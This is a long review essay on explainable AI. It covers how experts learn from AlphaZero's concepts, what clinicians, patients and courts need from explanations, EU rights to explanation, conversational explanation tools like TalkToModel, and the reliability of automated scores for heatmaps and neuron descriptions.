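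To filter these vectors, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the best move in positions involving a concept, and trained it on examples of that concept. They kept only the concepts that helped it improve more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could describe them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

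Four of the world's best grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. These are the numbers of puzzles for which they chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

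Together, the grandmasters' score on the puzzles rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the defence of the opponent's king, making it possible to sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's first move "clever" and solved two of four new puzzles on this concept, having solved none before.

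The evidence that the grandmasters learned specific concepts is weaker. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. They used random positions as a comparison to rule out general improvement in the early version of AlphaZero, but they had no comparison for the grandmasters, such as a group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

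Some ideas were also hard for the grandmasters to adopt. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a concept that involves gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost pieces. One grandmaster chose the right move before studying this concept and the wrong one afterwards. Grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

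### Do human words fit?

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples and never saw names for them. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and described one only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the board. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this problem is general, because people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a familiar word may mislead. For example, researchers used the name "sentiment neuron" for a neuron in a language model that tracked whether text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

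Researchers have also added new words to a language model's vocabulary by training only the numbers that represent each new word and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word let users control the length of a response. Another stood for the model's own concept of a good response, and using it in prompts showed what kinds of answer the model favoured.

Hewitt and colleagues expect machine concepts to diverge from human ones in systems that surpass people, since such systems must be doing something people don't yet know how to do. This is their answer to the objection that the concepts will converge as models improve. They accept that a long enough description in existing words may be able to express any concept, but think this would be impractical, like having to describe a house every time instead of using the word.

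Evidence also suggests that human vocabulary covers more of what a network represents than the objection implies. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from AlphaZero's activations, even though it was trained without human games. But the network may not use all of these concepts, and the finding doesn't show how much of what it represents falls outside human concepts.

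The objection is more serious for some questions than for others. If a hospital wants to know whether a program's output depends on skin tone, "skin tone" is the right term whatever concepts the program has formed, because the hospital is asking what happens when skin tone changes. If the question is what the program relies on in general, a human vocabulary can leave out part of the answer. A new word would help people refer to the missing part, but they would still have to learn what it means, as Hewitt and colleagues concede.

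### Seeing what one expects

Experts may also recognise familiar things in an explanation because they are looking for them. A dermatologist who expects melanomas to be dark may notice a darker lesion and overlook a slight change in texture. Hewitt and colleagues warn of a similar bias among researchers, who want to find human-like concepts in networks.

Some of the studies above included safeguards. The dermatologists didn't know which image the program had called malignant, so they couldn't adjust their descriptions to fit its verdict. The medical experts in *Explanations that Transfer* had to make predictions that could turn out wrong, which is harder than approving a description. Zafeiriou and colleagues compared the named features with random ones, and the X-ray researchers compared swapped markers with random patches of the image. In such tests, an expert's expectations can't influence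 how the network's output changes.

These safeguards work better against false findings than against missed ones. The audit's researchers admit that human biases may have hidden patterns that only the programs use, even though the dermatologists could describe anything they noticed. One way to look for such patterns would be to change only the attributes the dermatologists described and see whether the output changed as much as it did between the generated images. But the researchers could make a controlled change only to colour, because existing techniques couldn't reliably alter most other attributes individually.

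## What different readers need and how follow-up questions are handled

Even readers with no bias need different things from an explanation. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley et al., 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer who wants to improve the software needs to know how it interpreted the scene. The passenger may only need to know that the crash saved someone's life. A court deciding who pays for the damage needs to know which rules led to the car's decision.

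Gilpin and colleagues also describe what people need from medical AI. For a program that warns of possible heart failure, their account comes to roughly this:

| Reader | What they have to do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and fix faults | Technical detail, even if incomplete, that they can follow up with experiments |
| Doctor | Decide whether to act on the warning | The main factors in order, a comparison with other patients, and how the outlook would change if some factors did |
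| Patient | Decide what to do, perhaps quickly | The size of the risk in plain terms, and the next step |
| Regulator | Work out who is responsible for errors | Records of many decisions, including those that people made |

The table sorts readers by role, but one person can have several purposes. A doctor might have to decide whether the hospital should buy the program and, a month later, whether to believe one of its warnings.

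### One model and three purposes

Nyrup and Robinson define explainability by the inferences an audience needs to draw, and they turn this definition into questions. Who needs the explanation, and for what purpose? Which inferences does that purpose require? What information would make them possible, and who can supply it?

They apply these questions to a model that predicts whether patients who have lost consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. It multiplies nine inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. Three inputs are the patient's age, the cause of the injury and how long the condition has lasted, and the other six come from a brain scan. The model was right for 88% of patients outside the training set, some of them from a hospital in another city. It correctly predicted the recovery of seven out of eight patients whom doctors had scored so low that their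 families could legally have withdrawn life support.

The model's developers called it interpretable because it is simple, it uses inputs neuroscientists already measure, and earlier studies had linked some of those inputs to consciousness. Nyrup and Robinson agree that this makes it interpretable enough for researchers, who need to compare the model's correlations with other findings.

Reading the model's nine weights is not enough for a doctor who has to decide whether to use it at a new hospital, with different patients, before anyone has tested it there. The doctor needs to infer whether the same correlations will hold, and the weights don't explain why the model works. One of the most important inputs is activity in the default mode network, a set of connected brain areas. Studies suggest that childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants and long experience of meditation can all affect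 this activity. If any of these is more common among the new patients, the predictions could be wrong, and neuroscientists don't know enough to say by how much.

A doctor who treats these patients has a different problem, because the prediction is only one piece of evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme associated with recovery. One patient has a predicted score of 18 on a 23-point scale but tests negative, while another has a predicted score of 13 and tests positive, and the doctor must decide whom to treat first. The test adds little if the enzyme comes from the brain activity that the model already measures, but it could add a lot if the enzyme comes from an unrelated process. Doctors would need to know the biology to tell which is true, and some clinicians think they also need practice weighing the model's predictions against other evidence.

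The same model is therefore explainable for one purpose but only partly explainable for the other two. In those two cases, the missing information is about the brain, so no method for explaining networks could supply it.

Nyrup and Robinson use a traffic example to separate this obstacle from a similar one. Suppose a program predicts congestion at a junction from the activity in one group of pixels in the city's camera images. If the pixels show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, the prediction makes sense immediately. If they are scattered across several cameras, they don't correspond to anything people have a word for, and concept-based explanations can help. If they show a car park on the other side of the city, people can tell what the program is using but not why it works, and explaining that takes someone who knows the city's traffic.

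### Reasons to rely on a system

Professionals sometimes don't ask for explanations of individual outputs. Nyrup and Robinson describe a tool that Sendak and colleagues built and deployed in a hospital to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They weren't interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the cause wouldn't change the treatment. Two specially trained nurses monitored the tool and turned its outputs into instructions for the doctors.

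Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that medical professionals generally need what they call an institutional explanation. It gives reasons for relying on a system in a particular setting, including who designed it and with which clinicians' help, what the designers did about bias, and who will keep checking it. For example, a doctor may know that a melanoma detection program relies on appearance, as dermatologists do, and was trained mostly on pictures of light skin. The doctor can then tell, without a heatmap, which patients the program is less suitable for.

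The philosopher Alex London thinks careful testing matters more than explanation, since doctors already use many treatments without knowing how they work. Theunissen and Browning reply that an accuracy figure means little without knowledge of the test. Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs. Clinics often produced blurred or dark photographs, which the program read badly or not at all. The program became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

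They make a similar point about post hoc explanations. Patients accept a surgeon's consent form because they already trust medicine, with its long training and professional oversight. The form doesn't create that trust. Likewise, a heatmap reassures a doctor only if the doctor has reason to trust the people who supplied the system.

This is a good argument against giving clinicians only a heatmap, but explanations of the model are still needed. Theunissen and Browning discuss a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had treated these patients more intensively, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma at risk. A high accuracy score wouldn't have revealed the problem. Someone had to look at how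 the model treated asthma and recognise that it made no medical sense. An institution can honestly vouch for a system only if someone there has examined it in this way.

Keeping a system under review can also be hard. If doctors withdraw life support after the consciousness model gives a low score, nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. The institution that explains a system is often also selling it, and Gilpin and colleagues warn that good marketing can make people trust an untrustworthy system.

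### What people ask for

Interviews partly support the idea that users want practical information. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a system's output in their daily work, while the AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also learned about the systems by experimenting with them, and valued them for insights they didn't already have. They mostly left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, yet they said they had little legal or organisational support when something went wrong. This poses a difficulty for Theunissen and Browning's proposal, which relies on institutions to handle these questions.

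In 2023, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found similar priorities in a less serious application when they interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds. The users cared more about information that would help them work with the app than about technical details. They wanted explanations to help them judge when to trust the app, get better at recognising birds themselves, take more useful photographs and give the developers feedback. They preferred explanations that pointed to parts of the bird, as a person would.

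Studies of trust are harder to reconcile. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41. Participants ranked clinical validation and bias above explainability as reasons for trust, though they still wanted explanations as a tool. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) had 275 Spanish healthcare professionals rate 16 imaginary scenarios. Explainability had about six times the effect of stated accuracy (0.63 against 0.10), while a familiar interface (0.71) and agreement among colleagues (0.64) had slightly larger effects than explainability.

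People may misjudge what influences them. The comparison also depends on how much the scenarios varied accuracy, since a small difference would have a small effect. Experience could also matter, because Rahman and colleagues (2026) found that explanations were critical to clinicians' initial trust in a tool but became less important as the clinicians got used to it.

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study based on clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. This is possibly because a counterfactual can suggest something to do, which interests the person with the illness more.

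None of these studies shows that the explanations people prefer are the ones that help them. Gilpin and colleagues cite 1978 research in which people accepted empty reasons as long as they were phrased as explanations. An explanation that raises trust regardless of its content is a risk in a hospital.

### Explanations a person can challenge

People subject to a decision usually can't choose or inspect the system, so the explanation they get depends heavily on the law. A mobile phone company refused a contract to a customer in Austria, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that made it possible to understand and challenge the decision.

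The judgment, which datenschutz notizen quotes, requires a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The Court held that handing over an algorithm would not be enough, but that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if a company thinks the information includes a trade secret, it has to inform an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

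This test combines two requirements that earlier sections treated separately. "Actually applied" requires faithfulness, so a plausible explanation that doesn't match the calculation should fail. "Intelligible" rules out a printout of the weights. But a counterfactual explanation could meet both requirements and still be incomplete. The white law students whose counterfactuals changed only their exam score couldn't have learned from them that the network used race. A customer given a similar explanation might understand the refusal but miss the best ground for challenging it.

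Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, a person can ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the explanation must cover the system's role, it has to describe what people did with the output as well as the output itself.

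It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the Commission's proposal would have delayed Chapter III, which contains the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for Annex III systems. The final version replaced the proposal's flexible timetable with fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still lists the article in Chapter IX, so the delay to Chapter III doesn't obviously apply to it. But Chapter III also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and a company could argue that the right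 has no effect until those rules apply.

### From a typed question to a computation

Both legal rights entitle people to an explanation that someone prepares in advance or on request, but people who read it may well have another question. Conversational systems try to answer follow-up questions by translating each one into a calculation, unlike the decoders that answer directly from a network's activations.

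An influential example is TalkToModel, for models that use tabular data. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe how it works:

1. A language model translates the question into a command made up of fixed operations, such as "filter", "change" and "predict".
2. The program runs the command on the model and its data.
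3. It puts the results into a sentence written in advance.

In one conversation about diabetes, a user asks what the model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher. The program selects these patients, runs the model, raises the BMI values and runs the model again. The share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. If the user then asks, "What if they were twenty years older?", a special operation identifies "they" by retrieving the last group of patients from the conversation.

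Slack and colleagues found that the operations covered 30 of 31 typical questions taken from interviews with designers of AI products. But they had already excluded questions about the wider organisation, so an applicant who asked why the bank was using this network at all would get no answer from such a system.

Translating questions into commands is a weak point. On three datasets, the best language model produced exactly the right command for 64% to 77% of questions. For questions that combined operations in ways absent from the training data, the figure fell to between 24% and 51%. The program allows only valid commands, so a mistranslated question still runs, and the user gets a correct answer to a different question with no sign of the error.

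When a user asks which features mattered, TalkToModel computes several attributions, using KernelSHAP and four versions of LIME. It makes small random changes to the features that each attribution ranks highest, and normally keeps the attribution whose top features affect the prediction most. This spares the user a difficult choice, but the methods measure different things, and the test favours the one that best predicts the effect of small changes. Someone who wanted to know what set an applicant apart from the average might need an attribution that the program discarded.

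Even so, TalkToModel was easier to use than a standard dashboard. Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers factual questions about a diabetes model, such as which of two features mattered more for a patient. The workers completed more questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8% of those right, compared with 66.1% of the questions they completed with the dashboard.

A later study had less favorable results for TalkToModel. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 lay people questions about the same kind of data, and some questions needed several turns of conversation. With TalkToModel, their accuracy was only 59.0%. Nguyen and colleagues then replaced its conversation component with a general language model, which uses the whole conversation to pick one of 11 functions. These include explaining why the model being explained didn't give an expected output and finding changes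 that would produce a different one. If a detail is missing, the language model searches the earlier conversation for it or prompts the user. Accuracy rose to 92.1%, and users needed about half as many turns per correct answer.

Both versions used the same underlying explanations, so the difference came from how each version matched them to questions. One typical failure of the old version was misunderstanding what "it" referred to.

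The new version also uses a language model to write its replies, and in tests on 71 questions, between 6% and 9% of the replies didn't faithfully report what the function had returned. TalkToModel largely avoids this problem by using prepared sentences. Even a reply that reports an attribution perfectly can mislead if the attribution doesn't accurately describe the network, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether the attributions were accurate.

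Many chatbots skip the calculation. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, imagine a man who asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. He can't tell whether these facts influenced the recommendation or the assistant came up with the reason afterwards, and the friendly reply gives him no cause to wonder about this.

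In another of their scenarios, a health app suggests that a 72-year-old woman talk to her doctor, and she asks what she had said that raised concern. The app lists her fatigue frequency, average blood pressure and "medication adherence score". She reads the list twice but doesn't mention it to her doctor. The figures are accurate, but they don't help her start that conversation.

### When readers infer too much

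A reader may also fail to notice that an explanation doesn't answer their question. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine lay people about a network that scores applications for a higher credit limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a set of curves. Each curve showed how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

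Participants usually read the displayed information correctly. When the researchers asked for something else, participants made up a rule for getting the answer from the explanation instead of saying that it didn't contain the answer. Four took a feature's negative contribution as a sign of which way to change the feature, the inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score.

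Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably help. Participants tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told them what was wrong with their earlier reasoning.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built Explanation Navigator, which compares each question with a written description of what the current explanation can and can't support. If the two don't match, the chatbot tells the reader why and then runs a different method that can answer the question. They tested it with 316 people. Some saw only an explanation with a brief note, some used a chatbot that explained its limits, and the rest used the full system. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without a chatbot. For six of these, the right response was "cannot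 tell from this explanation". This is how often participants recognised them:

| Explanation | Note only | Limits explained | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Without a chatbot, people scored 49.3% overall with the attribution and 40.1% with the curves, less than the 60% they would have earned by answering "cannot tell" every time. With the full system, accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4% for the attribution. Participants therefore seem to have become better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, rather than just choosing "cannot tell" more often. No group in the experiment had a chatbot that supplied a second explanation without discussing the limits of the first, so the evidence that this wouldn't be enough comes only from the nine interviews.

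Some of the supposed mistakes are also debatable. All nine interviewees used the curves to judge which features had the biggest impact on the score, which Xuan and colleagues count as unsupported. A steep slope is a poor guide to how much a feature contributed, but a curve also shows what the score would be if that feature had a more typical value. That is a reasonable measure of impact for someone who knows what is typical. "Biggest impact" has no single meaning without a comparison, and the question didn't include one, nor did the participants choose one.

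In the conversations, a single explanation left out much of what participants asked about. They had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants, and a language model later classified 77.5% of the questions as unanswerable from the on-screen explanation.

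## Scoring explanations without human judges

Xuan and colleagues needed more than 300 people to measure how often readers misuse two kinds of explanation. Studies like that are expensive, so researchers often have a program score explanations instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels:

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
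|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the explanation's help |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | People see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program measures a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses |

They think the third level is most appropriate when studies with people have already validated that kind of explanation. It can also make sense when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

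AlRegib and Prabhushankar adapted this scheme to neural networks. In their version, researchers can ask people to judge explanations directly, use a related task such as locating an object, or test the network itself. They counted ten methods whose inventors had relied on people's direct judgement. Only three of these had gone through random trials. For the other seven, the inventors showed example pictures that they may have chosen themselves. The usual computed scores were made for questions like "why a spoonbill?", and AlRegib and Prabhushankar found none designed for counterfactual or contrastive explanations, such as an answer to the ornithologist's question about the flamingo.

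### Deleting the important features

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, argue that leaving people out can make a test fairer. Suppose a network recognises a car partly by the road. Someone who scores heatmaps by how well they cover the car would mark down a heatmap that correctly highlights the road. Their deletion score works like this:

1. Rank the features by the importance the explanation gives them.
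2. Replace the top feature with a fill-in value, such as grey for a pixel, and record the network's output.
3. Repeat with the next feature until none are left.
4. Plot the outputs and measure the area under the curve. A small area is good, because it means the output fell quickly.

The insertion score starts with the fill-in and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is good.

As an example, suppose a bank's model computes a risk score by multiplying four entries by fixed weights and adding the results. This applicant's score is 10:

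| Entry | Weight | Applicant | Typical applicant | Weight × applicant's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Debt, in tens of thousands | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Recent loan applications | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Credit cards | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

One explanation ranks the entries by weight, which is the gradient, and puts missed payments first. Another ranks them by weight times value and puts debt first. With so few steps, the average output can stand in for the area:

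| Fill-in | Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Weight | 10, 7, 5, 1, 0 | 4.6 |
| Zero | Weight × value | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 4.0 |
| Typical value | Weight | 10, 7, 5, 4, 4 | 6.0 |
| Typical value | Weight × value | 10, 9, 6, 4, 4 | 6.6 |

The second ranking scores better when the fill-in value is zero, and the first scores better when it is the typical value. The same is true for insertion. The result changes because the applicant's debt is large compared with zero but only slightly above the typical value. The fill-in value is therefore another baseline, and explanations that use a similar baseline score better on the test.

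Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result for linear models in general. With zeros as the fill-in, gradients multiplied by the input and Integrated Gradients both get the best possible deletion score. If the test adds random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best. When they compared more than 15 methods on an image classifier, the deletion ranking also depended heavily on the fill-in.

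Insertion rankings were much more stable, but for a bad reason: the score mainly rewarded heatmaps that quickly got the network past the steps where the picture was still mostly fill-in and looked nothing like the training data. These steps contributed about 80% of the score. Petsiuk and colleagues had noticed a related problem, that if the first pixels restored to a plain background form an oval, a network may confidently classify the image as a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because networks can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

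Picard and colleagues found that none of the common fill-ins both removed information well and kept the images natural. They propose generating a fill-in for each network, designed to keep the activations in its later layers near zero, which improves the trade-off between these two goals.

A score is also weaker evidence once researchers design explanations to maximise it, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does with insertion and deletion scores. Sarpong and Commey point out a simpler case, where some researchers test whether an attribution's credits add up to the change in output, even though some methods are built to guarantee this.

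### Scrambling the weights

Another test, which needs no fill-in, replaces the network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the heatmap changes, as it should. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

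"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would look sensible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

The result of a randomisation test can depend on how researchers compare the heatmaps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, and the pixels with the largest scores were still similar. But when they took account of whether each score was positive or negative, the correlation fell to about zero. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one heatmap for medical images scored 0.963 on one measure of similarity to the original after randomisation. On another measure, the most important tenth of the picture overlapped with the original's by only 0.109,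 close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

The result of a sanity check also depends on the test images. Guided Backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a finding that similarity can stay deceptively high because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation. So a failed check is a reason for suspicion, but doesn't prove that a method ignores the network.

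*FedXCrop* (2026) shows why the check is still useful. It tested heatmaps for a network that recognises leaf diseases. After the final classifier was randomised, the correlation with the original heatmaps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. Yet SmoothGrad had pointed to the diseased spots more often, perhaps partly because the spots stand out in the picture, regardless of what the network had learned.

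Passing proves little by itself. A method that used the weights only to generate random-looking numbers would explain nothing, yet its output would change completely when the weights did.

### A high score for the wrong cue

AlRegib and Prabhushankar compared two heatmaps for a scan from a patient with COVID-19, one from Grad-CAM and one from Causal-CAM, a later method based on Grad-CAM. They masked the scan with each heatmap and ran the network on both masked versions. The network classified both correctly but was more confident with Causal-CAM's, so Causal-CAM scored better on deletion and insertion. But neither heatmap highlighted the region that showed the disease.

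They present this as a failure of the scores, because the scores didn't reveal that the network had reached the right answer using the wrong features. However, deletion and insertion are meant to test whether a heatmap matches the network. If the network relied on something other than the disease, as the networks in DeGrave's X-ray study did, a heatmap that highlighted the diseased region would have been unfaithful and should have scored worse. Finding the network's mistake took someone who knew where the disease was. The example is also only one scan, and a masked scan is an unnatural input, so the network's confidence on the masked scan is imperfect evidence of what it used in the original.

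People can make the opposite mistake by treating agreement with a doctor as faithfulness. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, warns that better overlap between heatmaps and tumours doesn't establish that the network relies more on the tumours. The two standards can also favour different methods. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) reports on a study of lymph-node images in which GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, agreed best with pathologists' markings, while SHAP did best on a faithfulness score that tracks how the output responds to changes in the image.

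### Predicting activity from a description

Deletion needs a ranking of features, which a sentence about a neuron doesn't provide. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scored such sentences by whether another reader could use them to predict the neuron's activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description, such as "years between 2000 and 2003".
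2. A language model reads the description and other excerpts, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token.
3. A program compares these predictions with the neuron's real activations:

score = correlation(predicted activations, actual activations)

A perfect match scores 1. The researchers applied this method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. About 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8 according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, but about 1,700 did according to Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

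Huang and colleagues checked 300 of these top-scoring descriptions. On average, the neurons responded to only 64% of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the phrases the neurons responded to. One neuron described as representing days of the week responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also to "Philadelphia".

The score can miss such errors because it uses only ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001". The description can get a perfect score unless one of the random excerpts contains "2001". Huang and colleagues also copied neurons' activations between prompts, such as those asking which year follows a given year. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions suggested.

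Researchers have since extended the approach to features found by sparse autoencoders, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested four scores, including the original correlation and two newer ones, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model uses the description to decide which passages activate a feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

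Van der Ben and colleagues varied the source of the passages, the random sample, the wording of the descriptions and the model that wrote them. Together, these choices affected every score more than the type of autoencoder did, although researchers often use the scores to compare autoencoders. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but scores for individual features changed a lot. For three of the four scores, the ten best features from one random sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when the only change was paraphrasing the descriptions.

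Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a problem in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about models' features. A simple rule that counted the marked tokens without reading the description was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read it. The rule worked because the software that built the tests had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. The rule was given the number of marks in the inactive passages in advance, but a version without this information was still more accurate than the language models on 500 new features, by 90.2% to 84.4%.

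The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut, since removing it didn't change the scores of the one model Chen retested. Chen also didn't show that published rankings are wrong. But a score of 84% means less if a rule that ignores the description can beat it. Chen therefore recommends reporting the best such rule's score beside every model's score, and testing with shuffled descriptions. On ordinary passages, one model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it saw the right description and 0.013 when it saw another feature's, so the descriptions did contain useful information.

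### Can a language model stand in for an expert?

A language model can also grade an explanation directly, as an expert would. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) compared a language model's grades with those of legal experts on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained a network to predict from the text of a case whether the court had found a violation, then used two methods to extract the passages that the prediction depended on.

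One method, MaRC, did well on faithfulness. Deleting the passages it selected lowered the network's confidence much more than deleting random ones (0.78 against 0.45 on a normalised scale). But a legal expert judged that in seven of ten cases MaRC's passages neither supported a violation nor were sufficient to establish one. The expert said the same of the other method's passages in nine cases. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based", or dates cut off from the events they referred to. As with the COVID-19 scan, this doesn't show that the methods misdescribed the network, which may have relied on such fragments.

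Three language models then judged the same passages, along with some that another lawyer had chosen. Namazov and colleagues measured agreement with the expert using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. Showing the models examples of the expert's verdicts helped some and made others worse. The study had only 30 sets of passages and one expert judge, and the models are now more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about the best current models.

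Language models are better judges when experts have already specified what to look for. In *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote detailed criteria for answers to professional tasks, and experts and language models then judged whether each answer met each criterion. The best language models agreed with the experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.60 and 0.59, respectively). However, the models were judging answers to professional questions rather than explanations of a network, and the criteria already contained much of the experts' judgement.

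People also find it hard to agree on some qualities. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used language models to grade explanations of circuits. The models' kappa with human graders was only 0.48 on whether the plan for testing an explanation was sound, and the human graders also agreed less with each other on that question.

The question the judge is asked can matter even more. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language models rated explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but these ratings were little better than chance at identifying the explanations whose advice would have worked. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, one judge, Luna, ranked a working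 explanation above a failing one about 97% of the time.

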